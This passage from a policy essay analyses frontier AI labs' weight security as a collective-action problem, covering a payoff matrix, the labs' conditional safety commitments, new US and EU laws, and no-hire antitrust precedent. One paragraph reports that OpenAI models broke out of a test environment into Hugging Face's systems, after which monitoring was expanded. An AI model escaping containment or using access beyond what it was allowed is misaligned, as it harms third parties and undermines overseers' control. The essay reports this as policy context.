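His comparison of 90 percent of normal progress with no lead at all is too favourable to security, because foreign rivals make progress too. Suppose American companies improve their methods by 10 units a year and a foreign rival improves by 6 without stealing anything. The American lead then grows by 4 units a year. A 10 percent slowdown cuts American progress to 9 units, so the lead grows by 3 units a year, a quarter less. If the rival improves by 8 units, the slowdown halves the lead's growth, from 2 units a year to 1.

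Whether the slowdown is worth it depends on how much would otherwise leak. If leaks would give away half the lead and strict security stopped all of them, strict security would leave a larger lead over a slow rival (3 units instead of 2) and the same lead over a fast one (1 unit either way). Aschenbrenner's conclusion is probably right if he is right that nearly everything leaks now. It is much less certain if strict security stops only some leaks, or if the rival can learn a lot by distillation.

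### Two companies and four outcomes

An invented example makes the companies' own interests easier to see. Two companies, North and South, each earn 10 units a year if both have lax security. Strict security slows a company's work, which reduces its earnings by 1 unit. If only one company is strict, it also loses 2 units' worth of staff and customers to the other. If both are strict, thieves get nothing and each company gains 2 units. A company that is strict alone doesn't get this gain, because thieves can take similar methods from its rival. The first number in each cell is North's earnings and the second is South's.

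| | South strict | South lax |
|---|---|---|
| North strict | 11, 11 | 7, 12 |
| North lax | 12, 7 | 10, 10 |

North earns more by being lax, whatever South does. It earns 12 instead of 11 if South is strict, and 10 instead of 7 if South is lax. South faces the same choice, so both stay lax and earn 10, although both would earn 11 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule requiring both companies to be strict would make both better off.

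The result depends on how much each company gains when both are safe. If this gain is *p*, each earns 9 + *p* when both are strict.

| Value of *p* | What each company prefers | What would make both strict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | That both stay lax | A rule that outsiders impose |
| Between 1 and 3 | That both are strict, though it would gain by cheating | A rule with real penalties |
| Above 3 | To be strict as long as the other is | Proof that the other complies |

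The example is too pessimistic about a company with a clear lead. Thieves can't get its best methods anywhere else, so strict security protects those methods even if every rival has lax security.

### Do the companies want to be stopped?

Karnofsky rejects the idea that the AI race is a coordination problem. He told 80,000 Hours that too many of the players don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the field, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. In the example's terms, he thinks many developers have a low *p*.

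Karnofsky was talking about slowing down or stopping, and his objection applies less to security. A company that only wants to win gains nothing it values from a pause, but security protects what it has spent billions to develop, even if it dismisses catastrophic risk. OpenAI, for example, sped up its security work for a commercial reason, after DeepSeek released a rival model. But much of the damage from a theft falls on other people, so a company that only wants to win would probably stop at about SL3. At SL4 its *p* could easily be below 1, in which case Karnofsky's objection applies.

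He does not oppose common rules. In the same interview he said that a really low level of risk would require everyone to follow the same rules, and that government would have to play an important part. He objects to the hope that companies would slow down together if they could trust each other.

Three of the five frontier developers have publicly asked for common action. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes security as a "collective-action problem" and calls for common industry standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry at certain capability levels. These statements are weak evidence that the companies want common rules, since a company loses little by asking for a rule it doesn't expect anyone to impose.

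Companies also sometimes take on a large burden that their competitors don't share. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is twice Aschenbrenner's figure, though more computing is not the same as slower research. The burden also fell on computers rather than on employees, who might resign over it.

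### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, AI Lab Watch collected clauses in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tied their safeguards to what rivals do. Those clauses are now partly out of date.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, admit the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this text, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to it as the company's framework in September.

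Google warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). Its overview no longer has that sentence, and the framework contains narrower exceptions instead. Google may lower a recommended security level if other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security. It may also treat its own security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

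This makes some sense, because guarding a model does little good if anyone can download an equally capable one. But it also means that one developer can lower the standard for everyone else by releasing its weights. Google recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, and adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

Anthropic has changed the most. In its older policy, it warned that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In the July 2026 version, it lists plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and promises to do more in some situations. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can. It also promises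 to delay if it is clearly in the lead. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay its models.

Under these terms, Anthropic would be strict if the rest of the industry were, but it does not promise to be strict first unless it is well ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views on the change, replies in effect that the old promises were never as firm as they looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them if other developers did not make similar promises.

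All three companies are offering, in different ways, to be strict if the others are. This works only if each can find out what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know.

### Proving that a company is secure

AI Lab Watch expects companies to suspect their competitors of cutting corners, because a company can't easily prove how secure it is. Publishing the details would help attackers, and a year without a known theft is weak evidence of security. RAND wrote that the lists of measures for its security levels "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so two companies could both honestly claim SL4 and mean different things by it.

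The rules that researchers mind most are probably the easiest to check. Anyone who interviews at South, or has a friend there, can learn whether people work from home, leave their phones at the door or need permission to go abroad. Strict security can drive staff to rivals, but that movement would also give each company a fair idea of whether its rivals had adopted these rules. Gossip would not reveal whether a network is really isolated or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

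An outside auditor could check those. If one auditor tested every developer against the same list, by hiring attackers as well as reviewing paperwork, it could publish the result and keep the details secret. A company with *p* above 3 would then have the assurance it needs. Current reviews are weaker. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own main procedures.

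Auditors would also create a new risk, because someone who knows how several frontier developers defend themselves is an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. Auditors would therefore need to be vetted at least as strictly as the staff they inspect.

For companies with *p* between 1 and 3, an audit works only if failing it is expensive. In the starting estimate, slower work cost a company $192 million a year. If an audit catches half of the companies that cheat, the penalty must exceed $384 million a year to make cheating unprofitable, and it must be higher still if cheating also helps a company hire staff away from stricter rivals. The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation.

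### What the law now requires

| Rule | Status | Requirement most relevant to security | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers protection of unreleased weights | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
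| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit each year from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Obligations since August 2025 | "Adequate" cybersecurity for models and the hardware they run on | Providers of the most capable models sold in the EU |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 | Six companies |

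None of these rules specifies a security level, and none would bring a developer to SL4. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which helps explain why the laws require little that large developers weren't already doing. In a document on how it meets the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) says some of its existing practices go beyond current legal requirements.

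SB 53 requires a large developer to describe, in a framework, how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and from its own people, but lets it decide how strong that protection should be. Because a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, an ambitious promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had stolen its weights without causing such harm would not have to report the theft under that definition.

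*New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade news site The Paypers, sets out the New York terms. The Illinois law goes further on verification. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This gives auditors a legal role, but they still have no common security standard to test against.

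The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the most specific about staff. It asks each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and it lists background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights. A draft from March 2025 named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version in July did not. Meta refused to sign the code, though the Act still applies to it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its September 2026 revenue of $1.3 billion a week.

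The White House accord sets common dates, but each company writes its own rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the signatories accepted in December. Each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and have its minimum standards in place a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

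A separate federal scheme would affect researchers more directly. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which companies submit models to the government for a review of up to 30 days. During the review, the models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access to them. Every participating company would face the same restriction, so researchers could not avoid it by moving between them, but they could by moving to a company that stayed out.

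### Who stays outside

Start-ups are the most important exception, because the American state laws set their thresholds by revenue, not money raised. A company like Thinking Machines Lab could therefore employ some of the best researchers in the field and avoid the main duties for years. A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it also lets the researchers who know the most legally avoid strict rules by joining a start-up.

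A threshold based on the computing power used in training would close much of this gap, because a start-up would come under the rules when it trained a frontier model. Until then, its staff could still use what they remembered from their previous jobs. Rules that applied to individuals, such as a duty to report foreign contacts for a year after leaving a sensitive job, would cover that period, but a state could enforce them more easily than a former employer could.

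Some of the rules also leave out large companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, although both can afford the chips that frontier researchers want. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did sign. Smaller developers and those that release their model weights told Fortune they were unsure how they fitted into the federal review scheme, and some worried that customers would prefer government-approved models.

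Foreign companies are the hardest to cover. The EU's rules apply to all companies that sell a model there, including foreign ones, but European officials could hardly inspect a data centre in China. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to someone who knew American secrets. Strict common rules might make such an offer slightly more tempting, especially to researchers who had lost access to their work because of their nationality. There is no evidence on how many would accept, but any who did would bring the Chinese company insights that the rules were meant to keep from it.

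How strict the rules must be also depends on who isn't bound by them. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest likely attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, and writes that developers under the same regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If a treaty bound China's developers and its intelligence services, SL4 might be unnecessary. No such treaty is in sight, so common rules in the United States and Europe would still have to be designed to stop Chinese spies.

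### Agreements not to hire

Companies could also make the third premise false by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over similar agreements between pairs of them not to cold-call each other's employees. The department treated these agreements as illegal regardless of their effects. The companies settled and promised to stop. About 64,000 employees then brought their own case. Intuit, Pixar and the film company Lucasfilm paid them $20 million, and the other four paid $415 million in 2015.

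The agreements kept employees from hearing about better offers, which weakened their position in pay negotiations, though they were still free to change jobs. When Steve Jobs of Apple proposed a similar arrangement to Palm in 2007, Palm's chief executive, Edward Colligan, replied that it was "not only wrong" but "likely illegal".

Common security rules would leave researchers much freer than a no-hire agreement between companies. South can still offer someone at North more money, a better project or more chips, and the researcher can accept. The only thing the companies can no longer compete on is how lax their security is. A no-hire agreement would also let each company stay as lax as it liked, so it would help employers keep their staff without protecting anything from spies.

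Companies probably could not defend a no-hire agreement by arguing that departures leak secrets. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition led to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that competitors could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

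A security standard that the companies negotiated among themselves would still carry some antitrust risk. Limits on who can copy model weights are technical standards, and US courts usually weigh the benefits of these against any harm to competition. A joint decision to end home working or to make staff ask permission to travel is closer to an agreement on terms of employment, which the US antitrust agencies warn employers against. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a law requiring such measures, however, and that law would carry much less antitrust risk than a private agreement.
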